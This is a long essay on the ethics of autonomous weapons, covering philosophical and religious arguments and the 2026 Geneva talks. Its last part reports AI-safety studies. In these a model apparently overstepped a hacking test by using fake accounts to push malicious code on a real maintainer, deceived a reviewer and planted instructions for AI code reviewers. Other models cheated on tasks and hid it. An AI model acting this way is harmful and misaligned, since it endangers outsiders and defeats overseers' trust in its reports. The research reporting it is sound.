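Other writers focus on the person who is killed. In a 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons, Peter Asaro compared decisions to kill with decisions in a court. Due process, in a passage quoted by Skerker and colleagues, includes a right to "question the rules" and to appeal to human understanding, and Asaro thought nobody could automate that. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful executions, told the Human Rights Council that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), say that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill means abandoning the idea of human dignity. Some governments have used the argument in talks on a possible treaty, and *The machines must not choose who dies*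 appeared on the Red Cross's blog in August 2026.

Asaro's comparison suits police work better than war. A soldier shot by a sniper from half a mile away gets no hearing, and the laws of war do not require one.

The objection from dignity is also hard to make precise. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* says that anyone who wants a ban on these grounds has to find a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates dignity. One candidate is that the person who launches the weapon doesn't know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually doesn't know either. Another is that nothing has yet settled who will die, but that is also true of a landmine. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks why being killed by something that is not conscious should violate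 anyone's dignity. An avalanche is not conscious either, and it violates nobody's dignity, so any violation must come from the people who send the weapon.

Sparrow reached a similar view. He began with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war people must treat an enemy as a person, so whatever they do to him must be aimed at him, and he must be able to recognise that it is. When a robot picks the target, Sparrow suggests, nobody decides whether this particular man should live. But he saw that the robot might just be the officer's tool. The officer would then relate to the man much as an officer who fires a cruise missile relates to its target, and most people accept the use of cruise missiles.

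Sparrow therefore turns to what using a robot expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation, but they agree that an army owes some respect to the enemy's dead. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill as showing the same contempt. He thinks this shared understanding is enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons as evil in themselves, though he concedes that relying on it makes the case weaker than opponents of the weapons would like.

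Relying on shared understandings has a drawback because they change. People who grow up with armed robots may see nothing contemptuous in them. It is also hard to know how firm the present feeling is. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured opposition in principle by asking whether people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It notes that these questions are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on consequences, which would require varying factors such as civilian harm. Someone who agrees with that statement might hesitate on hearing that the robot would kill half as many children. Sparrow needs evidence that people would still see contempt in using the robot after learning this.

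Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons usually called evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, whereas a robot that fires an ordinary missile is no crueller than a pilot who fires one. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), a reply to earlier criticism from two of them, Sparrow rejects the explanation that such weapons are evil because nobody can use them lawfully. An army can put even anti-personnel mines behind a marked fence where civilians will not go. He can therefore argue that the wrong lies in what a weapon expresses, but this does not show that robots express the same thing.

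The people under attack may care far more about surviving than about respect. Sparrow considers a report that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes, which had human pilots, to Pakistani army operations, which did much more damage. He replies that they faced the threat of death either way, so their preference was not real consent. He is right about consent, but if one of the two attacks is going to happen anyway, their preference is still an excellent reason to choose the drones.

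Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard of comparison. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse itself by saying that other armies kill three. Soldiers are free not to kill any civilians, so he thinks it reasonable to expect perfection from them even though they seldom achieve it. It is fair to say this to a soldier who has shot a civilian, but it is less helpful to a minister who must decide beforehand which force to send and expects neither to be perfect.

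### A bargain between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues try to repair these arguments by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. Ordinarily everyone has a right not to be killed. In war, they suggest, it is as if each soldier gives up the right not to be a target and in return gains permission to attack the enemy. This tacit arrangement lets soldiers on both sides do their duty without wronging each other, as long as they keep to the rules.

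On this view, a soldier can give such a permission only to a being that can have duties, and having duties requires appreciating the value of human life. Skerker and colleagues think people learn this value by caring about their own plans and knowing that they will die. A machine has no plans that matter to it and no death to fear, so it cannot hold the permission. An officer also cannot pass his own permission on to it, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her tax papers may not send them to another firm without her agreement. By the same reasoning, an army would wrong its enemies if it sent trained dogs or children to kill them.

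The bargain can accommodate soldiers who kill from habit or bad motives, because Skerker and colleagues say that what matters is the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier uses it. It is not obvious how an unused capacity helps the person being targeted. A judge who sleeps through a trial could have weighed the evidence, but that doesn't help the defendant. A partial answer is that the capacity may still be used. Someone can wake the judge, and a soldier who usually fires without thinking may stop when he sees the enemy's face.

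A referee put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If the weapon is simple, it is only a tool, and the officer does the killing. If it is advanced enough to follow the rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers can include it in the bargain. Skerker and colleagues accept the first half, so their argument does not apply to a homing torpedo, or to a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen. They reject the second half, because a machine might follow the rules very well just by making few mistakes about facts and timing.

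That answer shows that a machine can obey the rules without being a moral agent, but not that the machine, rather than the officer, targets the enemy. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the requirements for agency are so demanding that only the most advanced machines of science fiction could meet them. If so, even a very clever weapon is a means by which an officer kills, and the officer already has permission to kill.

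Soldiers might also agree to different terms. The bargain is supposed to benefit both sides, and if robots accepted surrenders more reliably than frightened men do, a soldier could have good reason to let enemy officers use them. Skerker and colleagues also leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts, who never chose to join. They use the bargain mainly to explain why so many people find killing by robots grotesque, though one of the three says in a footnote that death by robot is no more horrifying to them than death by terrorist.

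### Human Rights Watch on compassion

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its report *Losing Humanity*. In one example, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could share her fear and see that the children were harmless, but a robot might detect only two armed individuals and a person running towards it. *Losing Humanity* also argues that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians, and that rulers could use robots without compassion against their own people. Arendt had the same fear.

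The toy gun example is weaker than it seems, because the soldier needs to recognise the scene correctly, and engineers might train a machine to do that without giving it feelings. Compassion also helps only if the soldier is calm enough to feel it, and Arkin's argument starts from soldiers who aren't that calm.

Compassion as a restraint is harder to replace, because it can save people like Orwell's half-dressed enemy, whom the rules allowed him to shoot. But this argument is about results, so a machine that spared as many people as compassionate soldiers do would fully answer it. Purves and colleagues would object to that machine as much as before. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* agrees with them. The analyst Paul Scharre had pointed out that the ways robots kill are not fundamentally different from those already allowed to soldiers. The article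 replies that the issue is the respect moral agents owe one another, not the manner of death.

### Reasons and Jonas's purposes

Jonas thought a torpedo had no purpose because it had no needs. Purves and colleagues require more than purpose of an agent that kills in war, as a comparison of four cases shows.

| | Purpose in the 1943 sense | Purpose in Jonas's sense | Can act for moral reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
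| Homing torpedo | Yes | No | No |
| Guard dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soldier without moral feeling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary soldier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dog gets hungry and can be hurt, so it has goals of its own by Jonas's standard, but if it spares a child, the value of the child's life isn't its reason. A machine that rebuilds itself might likewise have needs that give it only a motive to protect itself.

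Purves and colleagues took their account of reasons as belief and desire from later philosophers such as Donald Davidson, and they do not cite Jonas, Taylor or Wiener. But the account is almost the same as Taylor's 1950 definition of purpose, and it has the same weakness. If a belief can be as tacit as that of the man in the collapsing chair, the machine must lack something other than belief. Skerker and colleagues say that this is probably consciousness, which shifts the dispute to whether a machine can be conscious, a question nobody knows how to settle.

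Their point about mortality is closer to Jonas's claim that only life can know life, though they reach it through rights and duties. It has a similar limit. A man who no longer cares whether he lives can still see that a stranger's life is worth saving. He may have learned this when he did care, but something that never cared about its own life might learn it another way.

T.wai's *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence* calls machines "non-teleological" because they have no drive to survive and never ask what they are fighting for. One of its examples is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then destroys it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have called the Harpy teleological for that behaviour.

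Some recent writers return to cybernetics. Berberich and Diepold cite the 1943 paper and welcome its return to purpose as a link between Aristotle and machines that learn. They leave aside whether a machine that behaved morally would really be moral. Schwarz (2025) is much more critical in *On the new demise of ethics*, arguing that cybernetics treats even human beings as information to be processed and that prominent moral philosophers, including Derek Parfit, were seduced by it. Sparrow makes a similar complaint, saying that only a "deep-seated behaviorism" could make anyone think a programmed machine might behave ethically without being a full moral agent. Taylor had objected to the behaviourism of the 1943 paper, but Sparrow's main example is murder, whose evil he thinks lies in a web of feelings and responses that no set of rules can capture.

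## Religious arguments about souls, conscience and autonomous weapons

Many religious opponents of autonomous weapons argue that only a moral agent should kill in war because they believe God gave human beings something that machines lack, such as an immortal soul. Philosophers who reach the same conclusion can argue for it without mentioning God.

### Turing's answer to the theologians

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea that a machine could think. The first, a theological objection, held that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines.

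Turing accepted none of this, but he replied in theological terms. He said the objection limits God's power. In his view, God cannot make one equal to two, but He could surely give a soul to an elephant, perhaps after improving its brain to suit, and the same is true of a machine. People who find the machine harder to accept just think God is less likely to consider it suitable. Turing added that engineers who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do, because they would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

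Turing's argument is a good answer to someone who says that God could never give a machine a soul. But it gives no reason to think that He has done so, and a believer can accept everything Turing said about God's power and still doubt that any actual machine has a soul. The argument would also be awkward for an army to use, because if God did give a weapon a soul, the army would own a person and be sending that person into battle without asking.

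Catholic theologians object instead that Turing imagined the soul as a separate thing housed in the body. Two Vatican departments rejected this picture in *Antiqua et nova*, their January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, which Pope Francis approved. They followed the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that body and soul form a single nature. He thought every living thing, even a plant, has some kind of soul, though only the human soul survives death. On this view, engineers cannot build a machine for God to put a soul in, because anything with a soul is a living body.

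This objection is harder to answer than the one Turing discussed, but the answer then depends on what counts as alive. Jonas had the same difficulty with an imaginary machine that rebuilds all its own parts.

### What the golem lacks

In a tale from the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and stories, a teacher called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that one of his colleagues made the man, and tells him to return to his dust. Later writers called such a being a golem, from a Hebrew word for something unformed.

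The golem can walk and carry out an errand, but it cannot speak. Samuel Edels, a Polish commentator who died in 1631, thought this was because Rava could not create the power of the soul expressed in speech. Zeira's test resembles Turing's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A modern chatbot would pass Zeira's test easily, so either chatbots have what the golem lacked, or the ability to converse is poor evidence of a soul. The Vatican departments take the second view, objecting that Turing's test covers only the performance of certain intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity and moral and religious feeling.

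In later tales the golem becomes a servant and then a protector. Elijah of Chelm, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, was said to have made one that grew until he feared what it might do. In one version, it had the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on its forehead. The rabbi rubbed out the first letter, leaving *met* ("dead"), and the golem collapsed and crushed him. The best-known golem belongs to Judah Loew, a rabbi in Prague who died in 1609. The tales in which it defends the city's Jews against false accusations of ritual murder are much more recent, and owe most to a book Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909.

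Rosenberg's golem is close to what an army might want from an autonomous weapon, because it is strong and fears no one. In some of the Prague stories, the rabbi deactivates it for the Sabbath by removing a slip of parchment bearing God's name. One week he forgets, and the golem runs wild. The harm comes from the golem's strength and its maker's lapse, not from malice, which is why the legend suited Wiener.

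A thirteenth-century story has a golem that does speak. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man with "God is truth" written on his forehead. The man scrapes off a letter so that it reads "God is dead". He explains to his makers, who had not seen what was wrong with making him, that people will now admire them for creating a man and forget God. He tells them how to unmake him, and they do.

### Scholem and the computer at Rehovot

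Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, discussed that story in his study of the golem. When he heard that the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, was building a new computer, he suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One. Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed on condition that Scholem speak at the dedication, which he did in June 1965.

Scholem's speech was partly a joke, but he made a serious comparison. The mystics believed that God created the world by combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, and that a person who knew the right combinations could animate clay. The computer at Rehovot combined only two signs, 0 and 1. Scholem thought the mystics would have been glad of the simplification. He also pointed out that the computer could be given only what could be expressed in those two signs. He named Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann among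 those who had done most for the new magic.

Scholem ended by telling the computer and its maker to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". He took from the legend that making such a thing is a real achievement and that its makers may lose control of it, a worry people can share without believing in golems or God. He did not argue that the computer had a soul or could ever get one.

### A golem in court

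Rabbis also treated the golem as a legal problem. Tzvi Ashkenazi (died 1718), a descendant of Elijah of Chelm, asked whether a golem could be one of the ten men that Jewish communal prayer requires. He first considered including it because the works of righteous people count as their offspring. But Rabbi Zeira had destroyed the man Rava had made, and Ashkenazi thought he would not have done so if the man could have served in a quorum. Ashkenazi also argued that Zeira had not committed murder, because the Hebrew of the verse in Genesis against shedding human blood can be read as referring to "man within man", which he took to mean someone who had formed inside a mother. His son Jacob Emden agreed with him and compared the golem to an animal in human shape.

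Their reasoning would exclude a robot soldier from the congregation and allow its owners to scrap it. But it would also exclude a human who developed in an artificial womb. Few rabbis today would accept that exclusion, so birth is probably a bad criterion.

Ashkenazi was deciding what people owe to a golem. Older rules about fire are more helpful for deciding what a golem's owner might owe to other people. The rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about why someone who lights a fire must pay when it spreads to a neighbour's field. Rabbi Yohanan compared the fire to an arrow, which makes the damage the person's own act. Resh Lakish compared it to property, like an ox that wanders off and tramples crops. If an autonomous weapon kills somebody, Rabbi Yohanan's view implies that the officer who launched it did the killing, while Resh Lakish's implies that the officer failed to look after something dangerous.

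Under a further rule, a human court cannot make a person pay for sending fire with a child or someone without understanding, though the sender is guilty in the judgement of heaven. If the messenger is a competent adult, the messenger is liable. An autonomous weapon that chooses its own path looks uncomfortably like the child. Daniel Nevins, an American rabbi, discussed autonomous weapons in a 2019 opinion on artificial intelligence, which the law committee of Conservative Judaism approved. He held that human beings remain responsible for what machines do.

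### What the Catholic Church teaches

The Catholic Church has said more about autonomous weapons than any other religious body, partly because the Holy See, its central government, takes part in arms talks as a state does. *Antiqua et nova*, a document from two Vatican departments, states that only the human being is truly a moral agent, free to decide and guided by conscience. It calls weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention a cause for grave ethical concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It also repeats Pope Francis's statement to the G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

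Pope Leo XIV made artificial intelligence the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented on 25 May 2026. According to Mares's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’*, conversations with people in the industry had persuaded the pope to do so. Some had warned him of weapons beyond effective human governance. The pope wrote that lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", in a passage quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

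The word "self-aware" implies more than having a person who can press a button. The American government also wants human judgement over the use of force, but a March 2026 Defense Department paper, quoted in Independent Catholic News' *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, explains that this does not require manual control of the weapon. People can exercise that judgement earlier, when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer who approved a drone's mission in the morning and was asleep when it fired might meet the department's standard, but it is hard to see how that officer could meet the pope's.

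On 30 October the pope spoke at a Vatican meeting on the future of AI. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said there are decisions people must never hand over. He warned that a person on a target list or in a border-control database can become a mere data point, and he urged the states about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He argued that legal personhood would hide the people responsible and leave victims facing "a faceless entity".

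That reason is practical and would apply even if a machine had a soul, because a company that could blame its robot in court would still have a strong excuse.

The Holy See then submitted a position paper to the November conference. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it asked for a moratorium on developing and using these weapons. It also asked for a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or can be expected to cause "accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) adds that the Holy See wanted a binding treaty.

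The prohibition does not cover every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles in an empty sea would probably fall outside it. A homing torpedo is a harder case because it targets a submarine rather than a person, but there are sailors inside, and nobody who fired it would call their deaths accidental. A treaty would have to specify whether aiming at a crewed vessel counts as aiming at people.

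The paper also warned that the algorithms of opposing forces might interact in unforeseen ways and cause rapid escalation. This argument does not depend on theology. If each side's system responds to an attack with 1.5 times the force it just met, the force after ten responses is about 58 times the original (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58), and machines could reach that level before any officer understood what was happening. Engineers had already encountered the same problem in steering systems that overcorrect.

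### Which premises a non-believer could share

Religious writing on autonomous weapons tends to mix the claims that machines have no soul, that they have no conscience, and that human life has a dignity no machine may judge.

The claim that autonomous weapons have no souls adds little to the case against them. Rifles have no souls either, and most churches allow soldiers to carry them. The claim rules out letting a weapon choose targets only if such choices require a soul, which an atheist has no reason to believe. Having a soul also doesn't guarantee good conduct, since Catholic teaching holds that every soldier who took part in the My Lai massacre has an immortal soul.

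Vatican diplomats seem to know that the soul is a poor argument at the United Nations, and they usually talk about moral agency. Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) quotes Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who called machines "objects and not subjects", unable to think, feel, decide or be held accountable. In February 2026 another Holy See representative said that moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear when autonomous weapons become the combatants, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). He thought this would make wars easier to start.

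A non-believer could easily agree that the weapons of 2026 have no conscience, but might not agree that weapons could never have one. In 2021 the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva said that the capacity for moral judgement cannot be "programmed into" a machine, according to National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. A Catholic can regard this as settled, because *Antiqua et nova* connects conscience with a person's freedom and relation to truth and goodness, and ultimately with God. Without that background, it is a prediction about engineering, with the same weakness as the philosophers' claim that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules. A Catholic and an atheist might therefore support the same treaty today but disagree about it in thirty years.

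Believers and non-believers cooperate most on the claim that people have dignity. In Catholic teaching, people have it because God created them in his image. The Vatican departments insist that it does not depend on what a person can do, so an unconscious patient has as much of it as a general. Many atheists also believe in equal human worth, but those who base it on reason or self-awareness have to explain why the patient has it too. The Catholic account avoids that problem but relies on a premise about God.

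Religious writers have as much trouble as secular ones in getting from human dignity to a rule about machines. Human officers drew up target lists, and reduced people to entries on them, long before computers did. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, objects that a machine has no understanding of human dignity, and a writer on the ICRC blog complains that the person who authorises an autonomous attack never has to "look the killing in the eye". Both objections apply equally to artillery, so they don't show what sets autonomous weapons apart.

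Craig Hesketh's commentary in Independent Catholic News offers an idea that is easier to share. He quotes Pope John Paul II, who told scientists in Hiroshima in 1981 that they must form an alliance with the human conscience. Hesketh explains that in Catholic theology moral reason comes before technical reason, so being able to do something never settles whether it is permissible. Wiener was not a Catholic, but he acted on much the same principle when he refused to send out his paper. Hesketh also writes that these machines are as merciless as we are, because they carry out our will. On this view, the missing conscience is that of the people who build the weapon, and it would do more good in them than in the machine.

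### A Catholic case for military AI

Craig Albert directs the graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in the United States. He became a Catholic more than twenty years ago and once thought of becoming a priest. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) disagrees with part of this encyclical, though he says that a Catholic cannot treat an encyclical as just another opinion piece.

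Pope Leo wrote that "just war" theory is now outdated, because people have used it to justify any kind of war and there are better ways to resolve conflicts, such as diplomacy and forgiveness. The theory allows a government to fight against grave aggression if peaceful means have failed, it has a serious prospect of success and the war will not cause worse evils than it prevents. Albert does not think the theory is outdated. He argues that democracies must be ready to use AI responsibly in war to protect the same human dignity the pope is defending. He wants them to keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails.

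The two men disagree less about war than this suggests. The pope made his remark "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", so a country resisting an invasion could still fight with his approval. Albert's position then has some support in the old doctrine, which permits war only when there is a serious prospect of success. A defender whose enemy has much better weapons may have no such prospect, and would then have to surrender under a doctrine that was supposed to protect the innocent.

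They conflict more directly over who decides to kill. The encyclical forbids entrusting lethal or irreversible decisions to artificial systems. Much of what armies want from AI, such as sorting intelligence or planning supplies, could stay within that rule if someone checked the results. Jamming makes the rule harder to follow. With guidance kits like the ones Auterion promised Ukraine, the pilot chooses the tank before losing the link to the drone, so the decision is arguably still the pilot's. If the drone has to find a tank for itself, the decision is not the pilot's, and better guardrails would not bring the drone within the pope's rule.

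The pope answers the case for guardrails by saying that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." He fears that AI will make war quicker and more impersonal, lower the threshold for violence and accustom people to the idea that violence only needs optimising. Even a weapon with excellent safeguards could have all these effects, because it seemed clean. Someone who shares Albert's outlook could answer that an aggressor is more likely to attack a country that has renounced such weapons. Both are predictions about what governments will do, and neither man can draw much on his faith to make them.

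### What the Geneva conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. After three years of work on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, a group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a ban, reported that by August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work. Sixty-six of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its membership.

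Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the November review conference open negotiations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. On the first day, Russia held up the meeting by objecting to its agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines.

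The delegates agreed on a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The rules they propose may be binding or optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations, while the activists ABC News quotes also blame the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, though she acknowledged that it could be seen less favourably. The Red Cross regretted the agreement and again called for a binding treaty.

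The Holy See got neither the moratorium nor the prohibition it wanted. Its moral arguments may have persuaded some delegates, but under a consensus rule any one state can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

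## Whether present AI systems act on the moral judgements they state

Arkin would accept a robot that reliably kept to the laws of war, whatever went on inside it. Purves and colleagues would still object, because the robot would not be acting for moral reasons. A torpedo or a robot with coded rules is of little use for testing this disagreement, because it has no opinions about right and wrong to compare with its actions. A language model at least states some. If someone asks whether it is wrong to trick a stranger into running harmful software, a model will usually answer that it is and explain why. Researchers can then see whether the same model tricks a stranger when that would help it finish a job.

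### How a language model comes to state moral views

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. The collection includes sermons, court judgments and advice columns as well as threats and excuses, and the model learns to continue any of them. Developers then train it to give answers that people prefer or that fit written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. After this training, the model usually condemns cruelty and fraud when asked about them.

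Developers also train models to finish long tasks, such as repairing a program, and reward them when the result passes a check. The check may not reveal how the model produced the result. A model could therefore learn to talk well about honesty and also learn that a dishonest shortcut earns the reward. Only experiments can show whether what it learned about honesty in conversation affects how it carries out tasks.

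### The attack of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found a serious failure while measuring models' hacking skill. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, in which the model had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most the models could do. In 10 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 (a version of Claude) and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

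In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to an unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real developer, to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to have fixed them and tried to add the malicious code again. The code never entered the project, and AISI found no resulting harm.

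The test conditions explain part of this. Faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution in some runs, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. But in other runs the model acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had reasonably believed this, the attack would have been a factual mistake, like taking a camera for a gun, and would be little evidence of the model's values.

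### Replaying the attack

AISI tested this explanation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says it ran the study partly because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives the full results.

During a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

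With each version of the summary, they either let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether, for example, continuing would harm a real person. When the model resumed the task, a simulator made up the replies from websites so that nothing reached the internet. Each model resumed the task 225 times, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it still prepared or attempted the attack in every replay, though it may not have sent malicious code every time.

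Other models had the same gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer version of Claude. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three of the seven.

They also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 clarifications, and Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Three attacks is still alarming, but the explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, while sixteen statements about a real person had not reduced them at all. In this setting, the model's conduct depended far more on what it was forbidden to do than on harm it could describe perfectly well. A commander could leave the prohibition out, so this result is less reassuring than an army might think.

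The model's reasons were also suspicious. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an invented world. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Careless reasoning would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training details needed to show it.

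### Models that held back

To find out whether the July attack was an isolated case, the same researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack outsiders unconnected to its target. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the reasons in its working notes.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
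|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores. But if their notes accurately reflect their reasons, GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because the attack looked difficult, and it might do worse where attacking was easier. A record of good conduct is therefore weak evidence about new situations unless researchers also know what produced it. This is a problem for Arkin's standard as well as for the philosophers who reject it, because he needs robots that behave well in battles nobody has rehearsed.

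The newest versions of Claude did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. They considered that their conduct might be under test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have attacked less, or more, if it had believed they were real.

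Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the original records and reported unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In six of the eight less serious runs, according to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test. In five, it tried to plant instructions for any AI that might review its code.

Such attacks seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which versions of Claude got into outsiders' systems during tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. But the search mostly covered tests and training, and a weapon would work under the kind of pressure that produced the failures.

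A model's account of its own conduct may be no more reliable than its moral opinions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI caught all five models in another study cheating on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

### What the gap shows about purposes and conscience

On the 1943 view, purpose is a kind of behaviour, so one finds out what a system is aiming at by disturbing it and seeing what it corrects. Mythos 5 kept trying to get the protected data, finding another route when one was closed and changing its story when a reviewer objected. It made no correction when it learned that a real person would suffer. On this view, then, getting the data was one of its purposes and sparing the maintainer was not. Its answers to questions belonged to a different activity with a different goal, so someone who holds the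 view need not call it a hypocrite.

This is a useful way to read the replays, and it gives developers something to measure. But it doesn't explain why anyone would expect the answers and the attack to agree. People expect this because they think a person keeps a moral judgement from one situation to the next.

A follower of Jonas, who thought that only beings with needs have goals, would not expect a model's actions to agree with its stated judgements. On this view, nothing can harm the model as hunger or injury harms an animal, so when it writes about harm it is repeating words whose meaning comes from creatures that can suffer. This account is consistent with a gap between judgement and action, but it would also be consistent with no gap. Opus 5.5 did not attack, although it lacks a metabolism just as Mythos 5 does. The replays therefore give Jonas's followers no evidence against the cyberneticians,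 though they illustrate why he distrusted descriptions that infer a mind from a machine's words.

Human beings also fail to act on what they say. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a short talk. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who had been told they were late. Some of the students who hurried past were going to talk about the Good Samaritan. Few people would conclude that these students had no moral beliefs, so a gap between words and conduct cannot by itself prove that a machine has none. However, the students only failed to help, whereas Mythos 5 worked hard to deceive somebody and continued even when it described him as real in its own notes.

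### Language models as leaders in nuclear crises

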